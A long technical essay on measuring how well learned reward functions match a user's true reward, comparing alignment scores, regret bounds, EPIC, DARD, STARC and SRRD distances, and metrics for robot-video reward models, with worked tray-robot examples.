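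A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), replaced the artificial ranking with human judgement. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of videos from a simulated lunar landing, and eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward function to match those preferences. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change, and agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts. Agents trained on the rewards of the five who didn't see it did so in 20%.

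Muslimani and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but both averages have standard errors of nearly 20 percentage points. In the group of five, the mean and standard error are possible only if one participant's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four rewards hardly ever did. If one more participant's reward had succeeded as often, the group's average would have roughly doubled.

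### Accurate rewards and bad policies

The tray robot's planner chooses between two routes, and the test set can include both. A robot that trains a policy can behave unlike anything in the test set, so a reward that predicts people's answers on that set almost perfectly may still fail completely.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to learn a reward from preferences in three simulated tasks. A program supplied the preferences by comparing 52,326 pairs of trajectories using a known true reward. The researchers tested the network on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

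| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun instead of moving to its target. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the policy spun the arm much faster than it had ever spun in the data. In the feeding task's training data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which becomes negative behind it, instead of a smaller absolute distance. Almost every test pair gave the same result with either distance, but the trained policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

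In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the policy trained on the true reward, so poor policy training doesn't explain these failures. Comparing the two policies would have exposed the error, but the test set contained no such pair. This suggests that researchers should include the optimised robot's behaviour in their held-out comparisons.

Tien and colleagues also found that the more accurate reward model didn't always lead to the better policy. When the simulated user's answers contained noise, some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. All the users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often this happens with human answers.

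### When a small average error permits a large regret

Fluri and colleagues show that a low enough error guarantees low regret, and also that high regret is possible at any fixed error. These results are compatible because they hold under different conditions.

In the proofs, the error is the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards over the data, divided by the range of the true reward, and regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe for a given error and regret limit if every learned reward within that error leads to regret below the limit.

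The guarantee requires every action in every state to have a positive probability in the data. For any regret limit L above 0, there is then an error small enough to ensure it. Lukas Fluri, the paper's first author, gives a sufficient condition in an online summary:

error < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × D_min × L

Here γ is the discount factor, J is a policy's expected total reward, and D_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action. D_min is the problem in practice, because a robot with many possible states and actions will encounter some combinations extremely rarely.

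A robot that chooses one complete route shows where D_min comes from. If the planner picks T′ instead of the user's favourite T*, the learned reward must have overrated T′ or underrated T*, and the regret can't exceed the sum of those two errors. Each error contributes to the average in proportion to how often its route appears in the data, so

regret ≤ average error / frequency of the rarest route

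Suppose 1 route in 10,000 passes through a certain spot, and the learned reward overrates that route by 100 points but is correct for all others. The average error is only 0.01. But if the best route has a true reward of −12 and the overrated route has a true reward of −60, the planner chooses the overrated route every time, and the regret is 48. To guarantee a regret below 5, the average error would have to be under 0.0005.

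The overrated route would barely lower predictive scores. Only about 2 in 10,000 random pairs include it, so the accuracy is at least 99.98%. A test based on 60 random routes, the number Tien and colleagues used, has a 0.6% chance of including that route.

The negative result fixes the permitted error in advance. It applies whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits make up a smaller share of the data than that error. A learned reward can then overrate that policy enough to make it optimal and still pass the test. Sometimes no data distribution can prevent this. If the permitted error is 0.01 and there are 100 bad policies, no two of which share a state-action pair, at least one of them must account for 1% of the data or less.

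Regularisation penalises a policy for departing from a reference policy. With this penalty and full coverage of the states and actions, a small enough error guarantees only that the new policy has less regret than the reference policy, and only if the reference policy isn't already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. High regret remains possible if some deterministic policy is the worst possible one and its actions are rare enough in the data. How rare they must be depends on the environment, the penalty and the regret limit. The learned reward must overrate these actions by more to outweigh the penalty, so they must be rarer for the average error to stay the same.

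These results also apply to predicted choices. According to Lukas Fluri, a reward can give nearly correct choice probabilities on the data and still lead to high regret under a common form of the penalty. But he stresses that this is a worst-case analysis, in which a single bad reward function makes a distribution unsafe even if no learning algorithm would produce it. Learning algorithms do sometimes produce such rewards, as with the spinning arm and the misplaced spoon, but these examples don't show how often this happens.

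### What people compare when they answer

So far the user has compared trajectories by their total reward. This is the usual assumption, but Knox and colleagues argue that it describes people badly when the trajectories are short clips. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much of the best achievable reward was lost during it:

regret of a clip = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

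V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given state onwards. The formula is for tasks without chance events.

Two clips from room 1 each show the tray robot's first five metres. In one, the robot starts along the edge, and in the other it heads for the middle but hasn't reached anyone yet. Both clips have a reward of −3, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50% chance for either. After the clip along the edge, the remaining 15 metres have a reward of −9, which brings the total to −12, the highest possible. After the other clip, the best option is to continue past the people for a reward of −13.8, since turning back would give −15. The total is then −16.8, and the regret is 4.8. The regret model with β = 1 therefore gives a 99.2% chance that the user picks the clip along the edge.

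Knox and colleagues compared the two choice models using 1,812 answers from 50 people recruited online. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game in which a van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount with each move. They then compared short clips. Since the researchers knew the true reward, they could check which model explained the answers better.

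| Choice model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicts people's answers slightly better. Its loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical predicted probability of 57% for the answer a person gave, compared with 54% for the other model's loss of 0.62. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when learned from about 18 to 90 answers. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

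The regret model's weak point is its assumption that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to find, and the model still predicted preferences better. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot arm may have much less idea of what it could have done instead.

A wrong choice model can make the true reward seem to predict preferences poorly. If the tray robot's user judges by regret, a researcher who assumes summed reward will find that w* predicts the choice between the two clips no better than a coin toss. Accuracy has the same problem, because it also uses the summed rewards to predict which clip the user will choose.

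A wrong assumption about how people judge behaviour can make a wrong reward look good. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage function, which is zero for the best available action and negative for any worse one.

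In room 1, that function gives a penalty of 4.8 for heading into the middle and none for staying along the edge. Used as a reward, it predicts the user's answers there better than w* does and sends the robot along the right route. If the robot applies the same penalties in room 2, it will take the 40-metre detour, at a regret of 10. The predictive scores from room 1 would therefore wrongly rank this function above the user's true reward.

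Comparing clips of equal length can miss another error, even if people do judge by summed reward. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both sums equally, so the predictions stay the same. But Knox and colleagues point out that it can change the best policy when a task ends on reaching a goal. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, adding 2 points per step means it gains 1 point per step instead, so it collects more reward by never arriving.

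Suppose each metre the tray robot travels is one step, and we add 0.7 to the user's true reward for every metre. Each metre then raises the reward by 0.1 instead of lowering it by 0.6. All predictions about pairs of five-metre clips are the same as under w*. In room 2, however, the long route has a reward of 4 and the short one −7, so the robot wrongly takes the long route.

Asking about complete routes avoids both problems in this example. The constant would change the prediction for the two routes in room 2, and the user's answer would reveal it. The two choice models also make the same predictions when both trajectories start in the same place, run until the task ends and involve no chance events, because the regrets then differ by exactly as much as the rewards. However, complete trajectories take longer to watch, so the same person can answer fewer questions.

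## Distances between whole reward functions

A neural network that scores camera images has no weight vector to compare with w*, and training a policy on its output can take days. If the true reward is available, a researcher can instead evaluate both functions on the same situations and measure the distance between them. This distance should reflect how a robot would behave under each function, and the raw outputs are a poor guide to that behavior.

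### Different numbers, same preferences

The obvious distance is the average squared difference between two rewards over all transitions, where a transition is one step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that this distance can be large when two rewards rank all behaviours in the same order, and small when they rank them in opposite orders. Multiplying the tray robot's true reward by 1,000 changes the rewards in room 1 by thousands of points, but the robot takes the same route. Multiplying the true reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that never differ by more than 0.034 points in that room but rank the routes in opposite orders.

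Potential shaping is harder to spot. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory, whatever the robot gains on entering a state it loses again on leaving it, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. Suppose γ = 1 and the potential rises from 0 at the kitchen door to 20 at the table. The robot now earns points for getting closer and loses them for moving away, but every route from door to table gains exactly 20 points in total. In room 1 the long route is therefore still better than the short one by 4.8. Designers add such terms on purpose, because a robot learns faster from rewards for progress than from a single reward on arrival.

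Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if multiplying by a positive constant and adding potential shaping turns one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies wherever the robot starts and however the environment responds to its actions. According to an older proof they cite, adding any other term changes the best policies for some reward in some environment.

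Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of potential shaping if the task never ends and later rewards are discounted. The bonus of 0.7 per metre that sent the tray robot the wrong way in room 2 isn't such a constant, because the robot stops earning it on arrival. A distance that ignores added constants will miss this error unless the researcher also samples the state after arrival.

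### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which gives any two equivalent rewards a distance of 0. It begins by putting each reward into a standard form without shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently, and E is the average over them. The average reward for leaving s contains −Φ(s), so subtracting it cancels the potential of s. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ likewise cancels the potential of s′. The last term removes constants.

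A robot that can only be at the door or the table provides a numerical example of the cancellation. Its true reward is 0 for every step, γ is 0.9, and the shaping potential is 0 at the door and 10 at the table. The average shaped reward is 4.5 for a step from the door, −5.5 for a step from the table, and −0.5 overall.

| Step | Shaped reward | 0.9 × average from the new place | Minus average from the old place | Constant | Standard form |
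|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door to door | 0 | 4.05 | −4.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| door to table | 9 | −4.95 | −4.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| table to door | −10 | 4.05 | 5.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| table to table | −1 | −4.95 | 5.5 | 0.45 | 0 |

The researcher then draws transitions from a coverage distribution, which specifies the situations to compare and their frequencies, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The EPIC distance is

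D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exactly opposite rewards. Multiplying either reward by ten doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

EPIC can distinguish rewards that look the same in rollouts. In a 3-by-3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that lead to the same best policy as long as every move succeeds. If the robot sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even when computed in the grid without slipping.

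### A regret bound with a large constant

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ (1 − γ)⁻¹ × D

‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its frequency in the coverage distribution is at least the probability that either of the two best policies makes that transition at any given time. If K is finite, regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in an environment where nobody has tested the robot, which a rollout can't guarantee.

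The constant can be in the millions. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Uniform coverage gives each a frequency of 1 in 40,000. A robot whose moves always succeed makes one particular transition with certainty at each moment, so K has to be 40,000. With γ = 0.9, the factor in front of ‖R‖ and the distance is 16 × 40,000 × 10, or 6.4 million.

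For example, suppose that every reward lies between −1 and 1 and that ‖R‖ is 1. No policy can then lose more than 20 points, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.000003. In one of Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the estimated distance between the true reward and itself was as high as 0.00006, presumably because of sampling error.

Leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution tightens the bound. If each action leads to one next state, only 400 of the 40,000 combinations can occur, and the factor falls to 64,000. However, the bound then doesn't apply to environments where an excluded transition is possible. Even with a factor of 64,000, the bound is too loose for choosing between two typical learned rewards, so the case for EPIC depends on how well the distance predicts behaviour in experiments.

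### EPIC in a maze

Gleave and colleagues' main test was PointMaze, a simulation in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards with four algorithms. One fitted a network to reward labels, one learned from comparisons, and two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy alongside the reward. The researchers then trained nine policies on each reward and repeated the training in a second maze with the wall in a different place. They measured every distance with transitions from random actions, from an expert policy and from a mixture of both.

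| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
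| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The return is the true reward that the trained policies collected. Among the four learned rewards, small distances go with good policies and large distances with bad ones, in both mazes and with all three coverage distributions. The distances don't resolve finer differences. In the second maze, policies trained on the comparison reward did better than those trained on the true reward. With nine policies per reward, this could be chance, or the comparison reward could be easier to train on, which EPIC doesn't measure.

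Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat their own method, EPIC. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, and the expert has no reason to go there. When the coverage distribution comes from either one alone, EPIC wrongly ranks Mirage above all four learned rewards, although policies trained on Mirage are among the worst. EPIC detects the error with a mixture of the two, because the expert's actions take the point around the wall and the random actions make it stray from the path. Gleave and colleagues note that any method that tests a reward only from its outputs, including rollouts, has this limitation. They recommend covering all plausible transitions.

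### What the coverage distribution does to the tray robot

The tray robot's rewards apply to whole routes, so a simpler distance will do. We can correlate the routes' total rewards, rather than standardising single steps, and convert the correlation to a distance with the same formula. Gleave and colleagues call this episode return correlation and use it as a baseline for EPIC. They show that it goes wrong when the starting point varies, because shaping then adds a different amount to each trajectory. In one of their tests, two equivalent rewards were 0.56 apart by this measure but less than 0.001 apart by EPIC. The tray robot's rewards avoid this problem because they contain no shaping.

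If metres and seconds are uncorrelated across the sampled routes and vary equally, this correlation equals the alignment score. A is then at a distance of 0.14 from the true reward, B at 0.18 and C at 0.45. So A again ranks above B, although in room 1 the robot behaves perfectly with B and badly with A.

If the two features vary by different amounts, the correlation equals the alignment calculated after multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation. The distances below use three different samples of routes.

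| Standard deviation of metres | Standard deviation of seconds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | **0.14** | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1 | **0.003** | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.003 | **0.002** | 0.70 |

The closest estimate in each row is in bold. The middle row could come from a nearly empty building, where routes differ in length but rarely pass anyone. C gives no weight to people, yet it is only 0.007 from the true reward and ranks above B, which only gives them too much weight. In the last row, the routes are about equally long and some are crowded, and B ranks above A.

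The choice between minutes and seconds no longer matters, but the spread of the sampled routes now does. Dependence on the routes is easier to defend because a researcher can at least argue about which ones are realistic.

### Transitions that can't happen

When EPIC standardises a reward, it averages over pairs of random states, whether or not the robot can get from one to the other. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that this averaging fails for learned rewards. A network trained on a household robot's movements has no training examples of the robot teleporting across a room, so its outputs for such jumps are arbitrary, and they affect the EPIC distance.

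Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment instead:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the robot can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it can reach from s′. Only the last term can still include an impossible transition, and the jump is short because S′ and S″ are both close to the original step. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

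Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated arm. For each reward they measured the distance from the true one and trained a policy, and they repeated the whole procedure five times. These are the results with coverage from random actions:

| Environment | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
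| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls | Right for possible steps, noise for impossible ones | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher | Right for possible steps, noise for impossible ones | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | Learned from labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
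| Reacher | Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. It places the one learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward, although policies trained on it earned less than half as much as those trained on the other. DARD ranks the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 give no indication of such a large difference in behaviour.

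In Bouncing Balls, the true reward led to the worst policies in the table. The other rewards include shaping or were fitted to a shaped version, which probably made training easier. A distance that treats shaped and unshaped rewards as equivalent can't predict this effect, so even a perfect distance would sometimes give a better score to a reward that produces worse policies under a real training algorithm.

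DARD needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. When Wulfe and colleagues learned that model from data, the distances in Bouncing Balls hardly changed. In Reacher with expert coverage, the distance for the reward learned from labels fell from 0.184 to 0.143, because small errors in the predicted states had a large effect on the rewards. They also found DARD poorly suited to smooth rewards with short time steps, such as the negative distance to a goal. All the steps available to the robot then have nearly the same reward, so standardisation leaves little except noise. PointMaze, where EPIC did well, is one of their examples.

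### STARC

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), introduced by Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances between reward functions in a given environment. Only an action's average reward matters in that environment. If an action leads to the table half the time and to the door half the time, rewards of 10 and 0 for the two results are equivalent to 5 and 5. Rewards for impossible transitions don't matter. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and redistributions of reward that keep each action's average the same.

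A STARC distance removes all three. One way to remove the redistributions and the shaping is to replace the reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The average is over the states S′ that action a actually leads to. V(s) is the expected total reward from state s for a robot that follows some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The researcher then divides the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters, and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. STARC is a family of metrics because there are several ways to measure size and distance.

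Skalse and colleagues prove that every member of the family limits regret from both sides. Their definition of regret covers more than the best policies. Take any two policies where the learned reward rates the second at least as highly as the first, and ask how much true reward a robot would lose by switching from the first to the second. Express this loss as a share of the range between the worst and the best policy, and let W be the largest share for any such pair. Then

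L × d ≤ W ≤ U × d

where d is the STARC distance and L and U are positive constants for the environment. The upper bound means that a small distance is enough to keep W low. Because of the lower bound, a large distance always comes with some pair of policies that the learned reward misjudges badly.

Any other distance with both properties therefore agrees with STARC up to constant factors, but such distances can still rank rewards in different orders. If U is ten times L, for example, one reward can be several times further from the true reward than another and still have a smaller W.

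### The case against EPIC and DARD

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC has neither guarantee. Its upper bound on regret is relative to ‖R‖, the size of the reward function, and most of that size can come from transitions that never happen. For example, the true and learned rewards might both give a million points for teleporting to the table but be exact opposites for everything the tray robot can really do. If the coverage distribution includes teleporting, their EPIC distance is close to 0, yet the robot will choose the worst available route. EPIC's bound still holds because the regret is tiny compared with a million, even though that regret is the largest loss the robot can cause.

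For the lower bound, they give a pair of rewards that have a positive EPIC distance but order all policies identically in every environment. Both rewards are zero except for one action in one state. For that action, the first gives 1 point if the robot stays put and a small positive amount if it moves, and the second reverses these values. With either reward, the best plan is to take that action as often as possible.

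DARD was introduced without a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues also show that it can be positive when it should be zero. In their example, three states form a loop, every action leads to the next state, and both reward functions give 0 for every possible step. All policies are equally good under both functions, but the DARD distance is positive if the functions differ on impossible steps.

Gleave and colleagues had already written that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. They imagine a deployment environment that moves the robot to a random state whatever it does. If the reward depends only on the states, all policies earn the same and regret is zero, however different the two rewards are. STARC's lower bound is compatible with this because it applies to one environment at a time. In the random environment, all state-based rewards are equivalent,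 so the STARC distance between them is 0. EPIC cannot give such a bound because its value is the same in every environment. Someone who doesn't know where the robot will work may still prefer EPIC, since a STARC distance computed for one kitchen carries no guarantee for another.

### A hundred-metre detour

STARC gives the correct distances in room 1 because the room has only two routes, so two rewards either agree or disagree about which is better. B agrees with the user, so its distance is 0, while A and C disagree and have the largest possible distance, 2. In room 2, B's distance is 2 and the distances of A and C are 0, which is also correct.

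Now add the 100-metre route with nobody near it to room 1. It would cost the user 60, and no planner with A, B or C would take it. Acting at random to compute V, and using ordinary Euclidean length for both size and distance, we get:

| Estimate | STARC distance | W | Regret of the planned route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.10** | **0.11** | 4.8 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.39 | **0** |

STARC now ranks A above B, although the robot still takes the user's favourite route with B and the wrong one with A. The distances follow W closely, as the theorems guarantee, but W includes choices that a planner never makes. For example, B gives a higher average reward for taking the long route slightly more than half the time and the 100-metre route otherwise than for always taking the short route. The mix would leave the user about 19 points worse off on average. This is a real error in the learned reward, but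 it doesn't affect a robot that can take the long route every time.

Someone who only cares about the planned route should therefore measure its regret directly. W is more relevant if the robot may end up choosing among mediocre options, for example because its training algorithm stops early or something blocks the best route.

### STARC on random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances, including EPIC, DARD and many variants, on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. In this experiment they used ordinary regret, for the best policies only. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version with the same measure of length. Summing absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

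The way of measuring length mattered more for other distances. With EPIC's method of removing shaping, changing the pair of length measures lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. Still, STARC's way of standardising did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations.

As in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's experiment, the rewards were random rather than learned, so the correlation could be lower among rewards learned for the same task.

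A second test used the Reacher arm, where the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. The four comparison rewards came out in the expected order. But a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping came out at 0.90 instead of 0, and the exact negative of the true reward came out at 1.71 instead of the 2 required by definition. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the calculation turns noise into extra distance, which could explain the first error. Estimates this far off can still rank clearly different rewards, but the guarantees apply only to the exact distance.

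### Missing data

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) criticise all three methods on practical grounds. STARC requires V for every reward, and computing it can be almost as much work as learning a policy, which reward distances were supposed to avoid. EPIC and DARD need rewards for many transitions that a real data set won't contain. In a 10-by-10 grid where the robot can only move to neighbouring cells, fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 transitions can appear in the data.

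An example of the effect uses eight states and a reward that is constant apart from random shaping. Every step should have a value of 0 after standardisation. EPIC achieved this exactly when the sample included all transitions. With a third of them missing, the standardised reward of one step had a standard deviation of 2.84 over 1,000 simulations, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. Much of the shaping remained in these cases, so two equivalent rewards would look different.

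An alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds terms to the standard form so that it depends mostly on transitions that are likely to be in the data. In a 20-by-20 grid with moves to neighbouring cells only, EPIC did almost as badly as a correlation computed without removing shaping, and SRRD did much better.

In another experiment, a program had to identify which of several agents had produced a given reward, using the most similar rewards in a training set. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and than DARD in 24. For rewards learned by AIRL from demonstrations of robot manipulation, SRRD's accuracy was 91.8% and EPIC's was 87.1%. This shows that SRRD detects real differences between agents, but the experiment didn't test whether a robot behaves better with a reward that is closer to the true one.

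### Distances without a true reward

All of these distances require a true reward to compare the learned one against. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for data sets that contain a true reward. DARD also requires a model of the environment, and STARC requires at least a way to sample the outcome of each action. All of this is available in a simulation, but with a real user the true reward is missing, as it is for alignment and regret.

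Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to learn a stand-in from a very large set of human judgements and measure other rewards against it. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the user's true reward, a learned reward at 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But establishing the 0.05 again requires some knowledge of the true reward. The other is to learn rewards with several different methods and look for clusters, since a reward that many methods arrive at is more likely to be correct. This would fail if the methods shared a mistake. For example, if none of them had a feature for motor noise, they could all learn similar rewards that ignore it.

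Researchers still use EPIC. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) adopts a version for rewards that depend only on what the robot's camera shows. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) concerns systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. It reports that further revisions bring diminishing improvements, probably because they mainly adjust the coefficients of a weighted sum, and cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence.

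The same paper shows why a reference reward may be a poor substitute for what a person wants. On the walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The two raters, both from the research team, judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A learned reward at distance 0 from that reference would rate the hopping just as highly.

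## Scoring reward models that judge robot video

Many newer robots follow written instructions such as "pull the drawer out", and nobody has programmed a true reward for each instruction. Researchers train a neural network to watch a video of the robot, read the instruction and return a score. Most of these networks are vision-language models, which learn from images, video and text together. Like other neural networks, they have no weight vector to compare with w*.

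The models in *RoboReward* return one score at the end of an attempt, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. The model in *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) returns a progress value between 0 and 1 for every frame.

Both kinds of score measure how well the robot carried out the instruction, which may not be all the user cares about. In the tray robot's first room, the long and short routes both end with the tray on the table, so both should score 5. The instruction could add "keep away from people", but it would be unlikely to specify that avoiding a second near someone is worth a 1.33-metre detour.

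### Five measures

| Measure | How to compute it | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Value-order correlation | correlation between a frame's score and its position in a successful video | 1 |
| Policy-ranking correlation | agreement between the final scores and the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts | 1 |
| Success-failure gap | average final score of successes minus that of failures | as large as possible |
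| Error against human labels | average absolute difference between the score and a person's score | 0 |
| Preference accuracy | share of pairs in which the model picks the better attempt | 100% |

Liang and colleagues use Pearson's coefficient for value-order correlation and Kendall's tau-a for the ranking. Unlike the tau-b in Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, tau-a divides by the total number of pairs, so ties pull it towards 0.

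Value-order correlation is the only one of the five that doesn't require failed attempts, which is useful because most large collections of robot video consist of successful demonstrations.

### A reward that only counts time

Suppose the tray robot's reward model doesn't use the images and returns the fraction of the video that has elapsed. On a video of eight frames it returns 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. Its value-order correlation is 1 on every successful video, but it also returns 1 for the last frame of a video in which the robot drops the tray.

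A trained model could learn to behave like this clock. When Liang and colleagues train their model on a successful video, they label each frame's progress as the fraction of the video that has elapsed, which is also what the clock returns. A model can therefore fit these labels perfectly without learning anything about trays, and only other training examples can prevent this.

A useful reward model can also score lower than one that only tracks elapsed time. A model that returns 0 for the first seven frames and 1 for the eighth and last, when the tray is on the table, detects success perfectly, but its value-order correlation is only 0.58.

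A perfect correlation also gives no information about the weights. If the robot travels the long route in room 1 at a steady speed, and each frame's score is the reward for the rest of the route, the score rises evenly from −12 to 0 under the user's weights. Under A, B and C, it rises evenly to 0 from −16, −5.6 and −20. The correlation is 1 for all four sets of weights.

The other measures all detect the clock, but they miss other errors. Suppose a test set has ten videos, with five deliveries labeled 1 and five failures labeled 0. In one failure, the robot holds the tray just above the table and never puts it down. A cautious model gives every delivery 0.7 and every failure 0.2. A credulous model gives every delivery 1 and four of the failures 0, but it also gives 1 to the failure with the hovering tray. Both models' scores rise evenly during successful videos.

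| Measure | Clock | Cautious | Credulous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-order correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy-ranking correlation | 0 | **1** | 0.8 |
| Success-failure gap | 0 | 0.5 | **0.8** |
| Error against labels | 0.5 | 0.25 | **0.1** |
| Preference accuracy | 0% | **100%** | 80% |

The ranking and the preference accuracy use only pairs of one delivery and one failure, and the accuracy counts ties as wrong. Bold marks the best value in each row where the models differ. The credulous model scores better on both the gap and the error, but a robot that trains on it can get full reward by hovering. The cautious model gives every failure in the test less reward than a delivery.

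Policy-ranking correlation uses only the final score, so it can miss flaws in a reward that the robot collects at every step. Suppose a model gives 0.9 for each step the tray is close to the table and 1 for delivery, which ends the attempt. The final scores correctly rank delivery above hovering, but hovering for 60 steps earns 54 points in total, while delivering the tray in eight steps earns at most 8. The models in *RoboReward* avoid this problem by scoring each attempt once.

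Preference accuracy can also mislead because the preference may not come from the reward. Liang and colleagues' model has one output for progress and another that compares two videos and picks the better one. The comparison output chose correctly in 82.5% of pairs of differing quality, against 55.5% for an older method that compares only the final frames. However, the robot trains on the progress output, so preference accuracy could be 100% even if that output only tracked elapsed time.

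### Where the failed attempts come from

Four of the five measures require examples of failure, so the results depend on how researchers obtain them. *RoboReward* creates most of its failures from successful videos. It changes the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot would score badly on "clean the pot", or cuts the video short. It also uses RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by robot arms, many of them unsuccessful, with scores from human evaluators.

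The resulting benchmark has 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot. These are the errors of five of the 22 models tested, on the 1-to-5 scale:

| Reward model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | **0.665** | **0.768** |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

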